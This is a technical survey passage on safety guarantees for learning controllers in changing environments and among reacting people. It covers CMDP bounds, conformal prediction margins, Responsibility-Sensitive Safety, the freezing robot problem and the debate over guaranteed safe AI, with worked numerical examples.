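Ding and Lavaei (2022) study the constrained case in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, where the rewards, costs and transition probabilities can all change from one episode to the next. A variation budget B caps the total change in the environment and in its best policy. Their algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that old data do not distort them.

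For problems with finitely many states, one version of their theorem limits both the lost reward and the total constraint violation to about M^(2/3)·B^(1/3) over M episodes, up to constants. With a million episodes and B = 1, the limit is 10,000 units of violation, or 0.01 per episode. With B = 1,000, it is 0.1 per episode. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to M, and so does the bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the average violation will fall.

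The theorem requires the designer to know an upper limit on B. The designer must also know one of two other things:

- how much the costs and transition probabilities change within each interval between restarts, or
- a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode.

Ding and Lavaei consider it difficult or impossible to keep violations small without knowing how the environment will change. Even with this knowledge, their guarantee covers only the total violation over all episodes, like that of the model-free algorithm Triple-Q. Their example is an energy system that has to balance supply and demand over time, for which a guarantee on the total is enough.

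Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, adapt Triple-Q to changing environments. They again prove zero total violation when the number of episodes is extremely large, but now assume that in every episode some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

With a million episodes and B = 8, the algorithm restarts about every 1,000 episodes. The proof also assumes that the change is spread evenly, so each of the roughly 1,000 intervals may contain a change of at most about 0.008. A gradual change in traffic might satisfy this, but a sudden snowfall would not. A second algorithm doesn't need to know B, because it learns a suitable setting as it runs, but its bound on lost reward grows as K^(8/9) instead of K^(4/5), where K is the number of episodes. For a million episodes that is about 215,000 instead of 63,000, up to constants.

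A limit on total change is less useful when one budget covers the whole run, as *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) shows. Suppose a robot has 1,000 opportunities to work in a radioactive area, but its lifetime dose limit allows it to use only 500. Each use earns 1 unit of reward in the first half of the run and either 1.2 or 0.8 in the second half, and the robot doesn't know which in advance. If it uses at least 250 opportunities in the first half and the reward then rises, it earns at least 50 units less than the best plan. If it uses fewer and the reward falls, it earns more than 50 units less. The reward changes only once, by 0.2, but the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. The CMDP results avoid this problem because each episode has its own limit, so the agent cannot save its allowance for later.

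### Keeping the constraints after a change

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on simulated robots whose dynamics or tasks change abruptly. Forgetting old data helps an agent adapt, but the agent must then relearn when old conditions return. The benchmark therefore measures reward, safety costs and how much performance an agent has lost when a task returns.

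In two of the environments, a running robot (a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant") loses one or more legs and later gets them back, while the speed limit stays the same. In the third, a robot arm has to close a faucet, press a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in the way. The table shows averages over five repetitions for five of the algorithms. PPO is a standard algorithm without constraints, and CPO and CPPO-PID are safe reinforcement learning methods. EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues proposed, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

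| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental tension between keeping safety constraints and avoiding forgetting. The evidence comes mainly from CPO, which forgot far more than the other methods. CPPO-PID also enforces constraints, yet it forgot no more than plain PPO. The trade-off between safety and completing tasks is clearer. With the robot arm, the methods with the lowest costs completed few or almost no tasks, and an arm that does very little has few chances to tip a mug. These costs also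 varied widely between repetitions.

CPO's safety costs jumped when the arm's task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task came back later, so the agent had not kept the safe behaviour it had learned. The algorithms were told when the task changed, which made these tests easier in one respect than many real deployments.

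### More caution when change is too fast

One recent proposal makes the agent more cautious when it is unlikely to adapt in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trains one network to summarise the current conditions as a point in an abstract space and another to forecast where that point will be ten updates later. The predicted distance A is a measure of how much adaptation the agent will need. The method compares it with C, a distance from which the agent usually recovered safe behaviour quickly enough during training. If A/C is above 1, the method lowers the highest risk it accepts for any action:

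τ = τ₀ − λ·(A/C − 1).

For example, if the normal limit τ₀ is 0.30, λ is 0.1 and the forecast change is twice C, the limit falls to 0.20. A shield then replaces any action whose risk exceeds this limit with the least risky one available.

In a simulated motorway merge with changing traffic, the method mainly reduced violations shortly after a change. However, the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at random at each time step, so even a perfect forecaster could hardly predict conditions ten updates ahead. The reduction may therefore come more from general caution than from forecasting. C also comes from changes seen in training, so it may be too large for a new kind of change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a related method whose safety properties depend on accurate forecasts, bounded change and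 a safe action or fallback always being available.

### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction gives an error bound for any predictor, without a model of the dynamics or a kernel. Suppose a designer has recorded 99 prediction errors on data that the predictor did not train on. The 95th smallest is a 95% bound on the next error if all 100 errors are equally likely to appear in any order. The next error then has a 5% chance of being among the five largest, and only then can it exceed the bound.

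This argument needs exchangeability, the assumption that past and future errors could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Wear violates this assumption. Suppose the designer of the leaning object predicts its motion with b = 0.5 and records the errors while this value is correct. If the wind has a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% bound on the errors is about 0.1. Once wear has reduced b to 0.3, a push of 0.5 shifts every prediction error by 0.1, so the errors exceed the bound about half the time.

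Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, add a margin to the bound to cover shifts of limited size. They measure a shift as the distance between the old and new error distributions. If the designer knows that no error grows by more than r, adding r to the bound restores the guarantee. In the wear example, r = 0.1 is enough, and the bound becomes 0.2.

In their application, a car has to avoid other vehicles. It observes one feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative neural network produces synthetic prediction errors typical of that condition. The car calibrates with these errors and adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic and real errors. If this margin is large enough and the planner finds a valid plan at every step, the car stays safe for the whole run with at least the chosen probability.

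In simulations of ten increasingly shifted environments with a 90% target, both versions with a margin kept the car almost perfectly safe. A version with fixed calibration data had frequent violations when the car planned only once, at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of them, so feedback accounted for part of the safety.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing r requires prior knowledge. They estimate it from some data collected in the new environment or, for conditions without data, from the most similar conditions they have seen. Their guarantee also covers only one shift and excludes changes the car itself causes in other drivers' behaviour.

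### A guarantee on the long-run error rate

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and doesn't need a limit on the shift. It adjusts the bound after every step. Let α be the error rate the designer will accept and αₜ the rate the algorithm currently uses to set its bound. A lower αₜ gives a wider bound. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.019 and each success raises it by 0.001. If αₜ falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and no miss can occur until αₜ has risen again. Since αₜ can't move far in either direction, misses and successes must eventually balance at 5%. If the algorithm starts at αₜ = 0.05, the miss rate after T steps differs from 5% by at most 48.5/T. After 1,000 steps, it is therefore below 10%, and after 10,000 steps below 5.5%.

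The proof makes no assumption about the dynamics, so the result still holds if a motor wears out or a storm hits. But the result doesn't limit when the misses occur. A car whose predictions fail once every 20 steps has a miss rate of 5%, even if every failure happens at a junction. If the bound is infinite, it gives the controller no useful information, and the car has to rely on its backup.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to decide when a learned safety filter should intervene. The filter, ACoFi, works from camera images. A neural network gives each proposed action a safety score, and after the action the filter checks whether the score was too high. If scores are often too high, the filter raises the score that the task policy's actions need. When an action scores below that threshold, the filter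 switches to a learned safe policy.

The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a state with a safety score below the chosen threshold in at most a fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the network's scores, not to collisions. If the network gives high scores to a series of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the filter may detect no error until the crash. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learned safe policy is safe.

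In two simulated navigation tasks, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions that differed from training. ACoFi adjusts its threshold based on past errors, so it cannot become more conservative about a new danger until it has made at least one error in assessing it.

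## What happens when people and other agents react to the system?

People change their behaviour in response to the policy, unlike a motor, which wears out under any policy. Suppose a car always crawls past a crossing, and in 1,000 recorded encounters the pedestrians stay within 0.3 metres of their predicted paths. The designer takes 0.3 metres as the safety margin and trains a new policy that passes faster and closer. Some pedestrians now jump aside or stop halfway, and end up 0.8 metres from the predicted path. The recordings were accurate only for the old policy. When a change of policy changes the data that the environment produces, it is called a policy-induced distribution shift.

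In principle, people's reactions can be part of the dynamics. If the state includes both the car and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's next position depends on the state, the car's action and chance, as in any other environment. But a cautious policy never gets into the situations where a bolder one would operate, so its data don't show how people react in them. People also react to what they expect a car to do. If drivers learn that a certain make of car always yields, they may cut in front of it more often, and the cars' positions and speeds don't show what the drivers have learned. The test by Tangri and Calliess reweights recorded runs of the current policy, so it can account for a pedestrian's recorded reaction to braking, but not for drivers who change their habits after the new policy has been on the road for a month.

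Simulators have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, imagine a simulator that predicts one policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. The designer then changes the policy, and the new one has a one in 100 million chance of making an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model this confusion, and no check of the simulator against the old policy could have revealed this gap. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself.

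### Allowing for anything people could do

A designer can avoid predicting reactions by planning for every motion that is physically possible. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second is 3 metres from a gap between two people who stand 5 metres apart. In the three seconds the robot needs to reach the gap, each person could walk 4.5 metres in any direction, so their possible positions cover the whole gap. The planner rejects this path, and it would reject a path through any gap less than 9 metres wide that is three seconds away.

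Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) defines it as what happens once the environment is complex enough that the planner judges every forward path unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a feasible path typically exists. Stopping isn't safe in the worst case either, because a person 3 metres away could walk into the robot within two seconds. A designer who counts stopping as safe is assuming that people don't walk into stationary robots.

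Better forecasts of each person won't solve the problem. Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot with gaps of 0.8 metres between them, and the robot needs 1.2 metres to pass. Even a perfect forecast of their paths shows no way through. But people usually turn or step aside for someone walking towards them, so a gap would open if the robot moved forward. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports that earlier work concluded a robot needs a model of how nearby agents avoid collisions jointly. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built such a model and studied it in 488 robot runs among dense crowds.

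A planner that counts on cooperation can move through a crowd, but it may fail when someone, such as a person looking at a phone, doesn't step aside. *Frozone* (2020) doesn't assume cooperation. Its robot identifies pedestrians likely to block it and steers around the area where it would get stuck. The method aims only to make freezing rarer, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to eliminate without human cooperation.

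### Allowing for what people may reasonably do

Planning for the worst case is impossible on a motorway, too. A car in the middle lane with others on all sides can't prevent them from crashing into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, note that a car forbidden from entering such situations would have to stay in the car park. They propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules limit what a car has to expect of others. The aim is that the car never *causes* an accident, which is weaker than never being in one.

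The basic rule sets a following distance. The rear car assumes that the car in front may brake at up to b_lead. The rear car itself may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_own or harder. If the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

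Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b_own is 4 and b_lead is 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², its braking distance falls to 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres. In the worst case, a rear car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres will hit the stationary front car at about 6 metres per second. Errors about the rear car's own brakes matter more here. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs a gap of 58.8 metres.

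When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has its response time to react, then must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safety proof is an induction over time, like those for the leaning object. The gap is always safe before it becomes too small, and the required response prevents a collision until it is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the safety and optimality of the rules for following distance with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely.

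Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, b_lead, and that the rear car cannot know the front car's true braking ability. A higher b_lead makes the assumption safer but the driving more defensive. With no limit, the car has to treat every car in front as if it were already stopped, which in the example means a gap of 65.4 metres. They therefore want regulators to set values such as b_lead. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

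RSS uses no forecasts, so a new policy does not make its calibration data outdated. However, its assumed limits on other drivers' behavior must still hold when those drivers react to the new policy. If they respond to a hesitant robotic car by overtaking and braking sharply in front of it, the car may encounter braking harder than b_lead more often than the regulator expected.

### Losing confidence in a forecast

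A robot can also forecast what a person will probably do and become more cautious when the forecasts fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a standard model in which a person chooses an action with a probability proportional to

e^(β·Q).

Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. For someone walking to a known place, Q is minus the total distance walked. A high β means the person nearly always takes the best action, and a β of zero means all actions are equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model and update it with Bayes' rule after every observation.

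For example, suppose a person is 5 metres from her presumed goal and can take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right. A step to the left has a probability of about 0.00002 if β = 10 and about 0.25 if β = 0.05. If the robot starts with equal belief in the two values, one step to the left shifts the odds to about 15,000 to 1 in favour of low confidence. The robot's forecast then spreads out in all directions, so the robot gives her more room. Each step straight ahead shifts the odds back by a factor of only about 4, so the robot loses confidence much faster than it regains it. The actual method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

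The planner rejects a path if the probability of a collision exceeds 1% at any single moment, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic but argue that constant replanning reduces the risk.

Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to its goal. In one set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. With adaptive confidence, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than with the confidence parameter β fixed at either 0.05 or 10. In another set, people walked to a place that the robot didn't know was a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

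A replayed recording can't react to the quadcopter, and the model also assumes that the person doesn't react. The method can therefore detect that a person is behaving unexpectedly, but it can't predict that the quadcopter's next manoeuvre will startle her. Other planners forecast people's reactions and choose the robot's actions at the same time. These planners perform better in practice but provide no safety guarantees, according to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025).

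### A margin that depends on itself

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues try to guarantee safety even when people react to the system. They use conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past forecast errors and assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable. This assumption fails when pedestrians react to a car, because changing the margin around their forecast paths changes the car's plan, which changes how they behave and therefore what margin is needed.

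Their method breaks the circle by changing the plan in small, controlled steps. The car starts with a margin r that is known to be large enough. It drives the same plan many times, and the errors show that a margin of q would have been enough *for that plan*. A smaller margin leads to a different plan, which may change how people behave. The method therefore assumes a number κ that limits this effect: if the margin changes by one metre, the error to be covered changes by at most κ metres. The next margin has to cover q plus κ times the change in the margin. If q is smaller than r, the smallest such margin is

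(q + κ·r) / (1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, q = 1 and κ = 0.25, the next margin is 1.2 metres. This changes the margin by 0.8 metres, so people's reactions can add at most 0.2 metres to the required 1 metre. A car that went straight to a margin of 1 metre might need 1.25 metres, because its plan would have changed more.

The theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that each new plan is safe with at least the chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments. The confidence is below 100% because the recorded runs may be unrepresentative. It applies to one update at a time, so over 20 updates the 5% allowances for error add up to 100%, and the theorem no longer limits the chance that at least one plan is less safe than guaranteed.

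The designer has to supply a limit on how strongly people react and a safe initial margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest making the initial margin large enough to be safe for any permissible policy. This is the worst-case approach again, and in a crowd the planner may find no path that keeps such a large margin.

The limit on reactions is hard to obtain. The paper's formula for it multiplies worst cases over the whole run. For the paper's simulated car and pedestrian, if the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart, we calculate that the formula allows the pedestrian to move about 190 metres for each metre per second of change in the car's velocity. A change of 0.01 metres per second moves the car by at most 5 centimetres over the five-second run, yet the formula allows the pedestrian to move 1.9 metres in response. The paper acknowledges that the formula can be overly conservative and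 suggests estimating the sensitivity from data instead. That estimate can be too low if people react more sharply to a plan the designer hasn't tried.

The margin provably converges if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, the proof bounds the margin's distance from its final value, and each update multiplies this bound by 2κ/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.25 the factor is 0.67, so the bound shrinks. For κ = 0.6 the factor is 3, so the proof gives no useful bound.

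In the car experiment, the simulated pedestrian moved away when the car came close, but the forecasts ignored this reaction. With 1,000 runs per update, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least about 90% of runs, as intended. Without the correction for reactions, the margin almost never contained the pedestrian's path in the early updates, though it recovered later. Two versions that calibrated only once had margins of about 0.54 metres, which also almost never contained the path. These forecast failures were not necessarily collisions, since a pedestrian who moves away from the car can leave the margin safely.

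In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. The margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. This run used κ = 0.6, for which the convergence proof doesn't apply. Every method, including those without any correction, was safe in all the test runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training and hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin, but not that the correction prevents collisions.

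### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study the same circular problem but don't require a safe start. Their robot first drives with no margin for forecast errors. It records the errors, computes a margin from them, drives with that margin, and repeats the process until the margin stops changing. Each new margin is a weighted average of the old one and the newly computed one, to avoid large jumps.

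Their theorem guarantees that the process converges if a change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next round's margin. More precisely, one constant limits how much everyone's behaviour changes when the margin changes, another limits how much the computed margin changes when the behaviour changes, and their product must be below 1. At the final margin, the errors are again representative, and the robot is safe with the chosen probability. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety in earlier rounds, and in the first round of one experiment, 42.5% of runs ended in a collision. The method therefore needs a simulator in which people react as real people would.

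Binny and Dixit tested the method with simulated vehicles. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle tests, while all of them did in the three-vehicle tests. The "one-time" method computes the margin once, from the same total amount of calibration data. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collides. The third column shows how often a vehicle's actual position was outside the margin around its forecast. The designers wanted to limit this to 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

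| Method | Collisions | Outside the margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles, one-time | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated with retrained forecasts | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles, one-time | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
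| Three vehicles, repeated with retrained forecasts | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the one-time margin was too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. The one-time method had no collisions, while the repeated methods had one and three in 200 runs, but this difference is too small to rank them on safety. With three vehicles, the one-time margin was too small, and the method exceeded its 10% limit by a factor of four. The repeated method without retraining also slightly exceeded the 10% limit. The designer of a one-time method therefore doesn't know whether the margin will be too large or too small.

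### When every agent is learning

These methods model people as reacting in a fixed way, but another learning agent changes how it reacts. If robots A and B both update their policies every week, A's model of B from last week describes B before it responded to A's latest update. A's designer could restore fixed dynamics only by including B's learning algorithm and all its internal settings in the state, and B's owner is unlikely to publish those.

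Two robots that adapt to each other may never settle on stable margins. Suppose each robot needs a smaller margin when the other keeps a larger one, and after each round sets its own margin to 2 − k × (the other's last margin). Both start at 1 metre. With k = 0.5, the margins go to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375, and settle at 1.33. With k = 1.2, they go to 0.8, 1.04 and 0.75, and the swings keep growing. If both robots move only halfway to the new margin each time, still with k = 1.2, the swings die out. But any small difference between their margins then grows by 10% per round, so one robot's margin shrinks while the other's increases.

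In the version of the three-vehicle experiment without retraining, the margins met the stopping criterion after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit continued, the margins began to change again and oscillated, especially with less smoothing. They conclude that the final margin is unstable in this case. The theorem's guarantee applies only if the margins converge, so good test results after the fourth round are not enough to establish it.

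Safety guarantees that hold while agents adapt to each other work by limiting each agent's actions, so they don't depend on predicting them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users keep to the RSS assumptions and respond properly to dangerous situations, there will be no accidents. The proof doesn't depend on how a driver chooses among the permitted actions, so the drivers can be learning algorithms that change every day. However, each driver must keep to the limits at every step, including while it is learning. If b_lead, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front, is 8 m/s², a car that brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child breaks an assumption that the car behind relies on.

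## What is a guarantee that depends on an unproven model worth as evidence of safety?

If all road users follow the RSS rules, there will be no accidents, but a regulator also has to consider the chance that some of them won't. Similarly, the other guarantees described so far limit the probability of a violation if their assumptions are true, but a decision to deploy the system depends on the total probability of a violation, including cases where the assumptions are false.

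### Adding the doubt to the proof

Let V be the event that the system violates its constraint, and let A be the event that all the theorem's assumptions are true. Then

P(V) = P(V | A)·P(A) + P(V | not A)·P(not A).

The theorem ensures that P(V | A) is at most δ. It doesn't limit P(V | not A), which could be as high as 1. The designer can therefore conclude only that

P(V) ≤ δ + P(not A).

For example, if δ is one in a million and the designer has a 5% doubt about the model, the limit is 5.0001%. A proof that lowered δ to one in a billion, or even to zero by showing that the constraint always holds, would hardly change this. Reducing the doubt from 5% to 4% lowers the limit 10,000 times as much as reducing δ to zero.

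Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied the same formula to global catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable*. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the total probability is just over one in a million. A flaw could mean that the risk is lower than the report's figure, but when a figure is this close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Similarly, most of the possible risk from the Large Hadron Collider comes from the chance that its safety assessment is flawed, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

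The actual risk may be far below the 5% limit, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a serious violation. If the filter for the leaning object assumes that b is at least 0.4 and the true value is 0.39, the object settles at most 0.005 outside its interval. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features precisely enough, rather than whether it is correct. If an excess of 0.005 is harmless, the range for b is adequate even though it excludes the true value.

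A 5% doubt about a model applies to all the robots that use it at once. If a manufacturer controls 10,000 robots with the same model, there is a 95% chance that almost none of them violate the constraint and a 5% chance that the same error affects all of them. Running more robots therefore doesn't average out the risk, and the 5% isn't the share of runs that will fail.

### Can anyone put a number on the doubt?

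Ord and colleagues roughly estimated how often papers are seriously flawed from the rate at which journals retract them. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was 0.006%. A statistical model gave a rate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But the retraction rate is weak evidence about whether an equation describes a particular robot.

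They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the leaning object, the theory is mechanics, the model is the equation with its range for b, and the calculations are the proof and the software. Suppose the designer is 99.9% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations. Multiplying these gives 94.0%, which leaves 6.0% doubt. If a theorem prover removed all doubt about the calculations, 5.1% doubt would remain. Checking the calculations is still useful because published proofs contain errors, like the one Ma and colleagues had to correct in their theorem for robust CMDPs.

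A designer could also use past experience to estimate the chance that a model is inadequate. If a team has built 60 comparable models and all of them proved adequate, the chance that the next one is inadequate is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. To lower that bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million comparable models, all of them adequate. Someone also has to judge which models are comparable.

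In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because experts can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true, and much of the uncertainty is epistemic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using imprecise and contested probabilities on the grounds that someone has to choose, and doing nothing is also a choice.

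One expert may estimate 5% where another estimates 1% or 20%. That difference can determine whether to deploy the system, but a δ of one in a million is negligible next to any of these estimates.

### What a conditional proof adds

AI safety researchers now debate the value of such proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed that developers should provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof is relative to the world model, so the guarantee has the same if-then form as the theorem about the leaning object.

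Supporters argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least lets others inspect those assumptions. Even a learning-theory result that holds for any distribution of data assumes that the distribution stays the same after training. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly argues for explicit claims because no system can be dependable under all conditions.

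A proof also lets the designer test the model instead of testing for violations directly. Every step of every run then gives a measurement to compare with the model's prediction. Without a proof, it takes about three million safe runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below one in a million per run.

Safe test runs reduce doubt about a model more when its errors would cause frequent violations. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is inadequate, and an inadequate model would cause a violation in 10% of runs. After 50 safe runs, Bayes' rule reduces that chance to 0.03%. If an inadequate model would cause a violation in only 0.1% of runs, the chance is still 4.8% after 50 safe runs, and the risk of at least one violation in the next 1,000 runs is about 3%. Checking each step can find some of these errors sooner, but not those in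 states that the tests never reach.

The strongest argument for the approach is that a model can be useful without being precise. To keep a tank from overheating, a designer may only need to know that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Uncertainty sets work the same way. Supporters also propose certifying a system for only a short period at a time, with runtime monitors and a backup in case the model is wrong.

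Overapproximation works well for an unknown number, such as b, but it can miss a mechanism that nobody included. For instance, supporters suggest that a model could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could let it into a human cell. This is much easier than simulating a human body, and it is conservative, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check would be sound for infection, but a genetic sequence that passes it might still do harm in another way, for example if someone inserted it directly into human DNA.

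### When the model is the harder problem

Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that building an accurate model of a complex environment may be harder than the original safety problem. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for faults in its landing software, but their results did not cover the physical landing. No carmaker can prove that its self-driving cars will never crash. Models of how a drug affects a patient or how a crowd reacts to a robot are much less reliable than models of a car's brakes.

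Making a model more cautious doesn't remove this difficulty. One commenter in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that caution gains little, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts the world well at all. The commenter's example is a model that must distinguish safe code from code with an unknown vulnerability. A very cautious model could reject all code, but the system would then be unusable, like the robot that freezes in a crowd.

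In aviation, engineers have built very safe systems using models, but the remaining failures come mainly from what the models and requirements leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements, and sometimes to the description of the environment or the analysis of hazards behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic control system, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor.

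The critics' argument is weaker where the designer can choose what to model. A nuclear plant's protection system keeps a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, within limits that engineers know to be safe, so it doesn't need a detailed model of the reactor core. Engineers can also change the system to make it easier to model. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. An argument that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that an explosive configuration is unlikely, because the argument needs fewer assumptions.

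Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept part of the objection. They expect the approach to work in fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or systems whose safety depends on what individual people do. The disagreement is partly about how many important applications fall into the first group, and how soon AI systems could help people build models for the second.

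A proof can also make people less careful. Suppose a robot has a 20% risk of leaving its work area during its lifetime, and a fence prevents injury nine times out of ten when it does. The risk of injury is then 2%. A new controller with a proof reduces the risk of leaving the area to at most 5%, and the risk of injury to at most 0.5% with the fence in place. If the owner takes the fence down because of the proof, the risk of injury can rise to 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in this kind of work.

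A second safeguard reduces the doubt if it relies on different assumptions. If two safeguards each have a 5% chance of resting on a false assumption, the chance that both do is 0.25% if these chances are independent, but 2.5% if the second assumption is false half the time when the first one is. Two safety filters trained in the same simulator probably share many errors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that designers cannot simply assume independence, and that it is very difficult to measure how much a second, different safeguard helps.

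### Dividing the remaining risk into parts

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a way to include model errors in the guarantee. They consider it impractical to prove that an AI system controlling a physical machine is safe in every scenario. Instead, they want designers to prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, then lower the threshold over time. They cite thresholds of one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

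The designer first uses formal methods to prove safety for as many scenarios as possible. For the rest, the designer adds four quantities, and the total must be below θ.

- The failure rate in a sample of simulated scenarios.
- The sampling error, which is the difference between that rate and the simulator's true failure rate.
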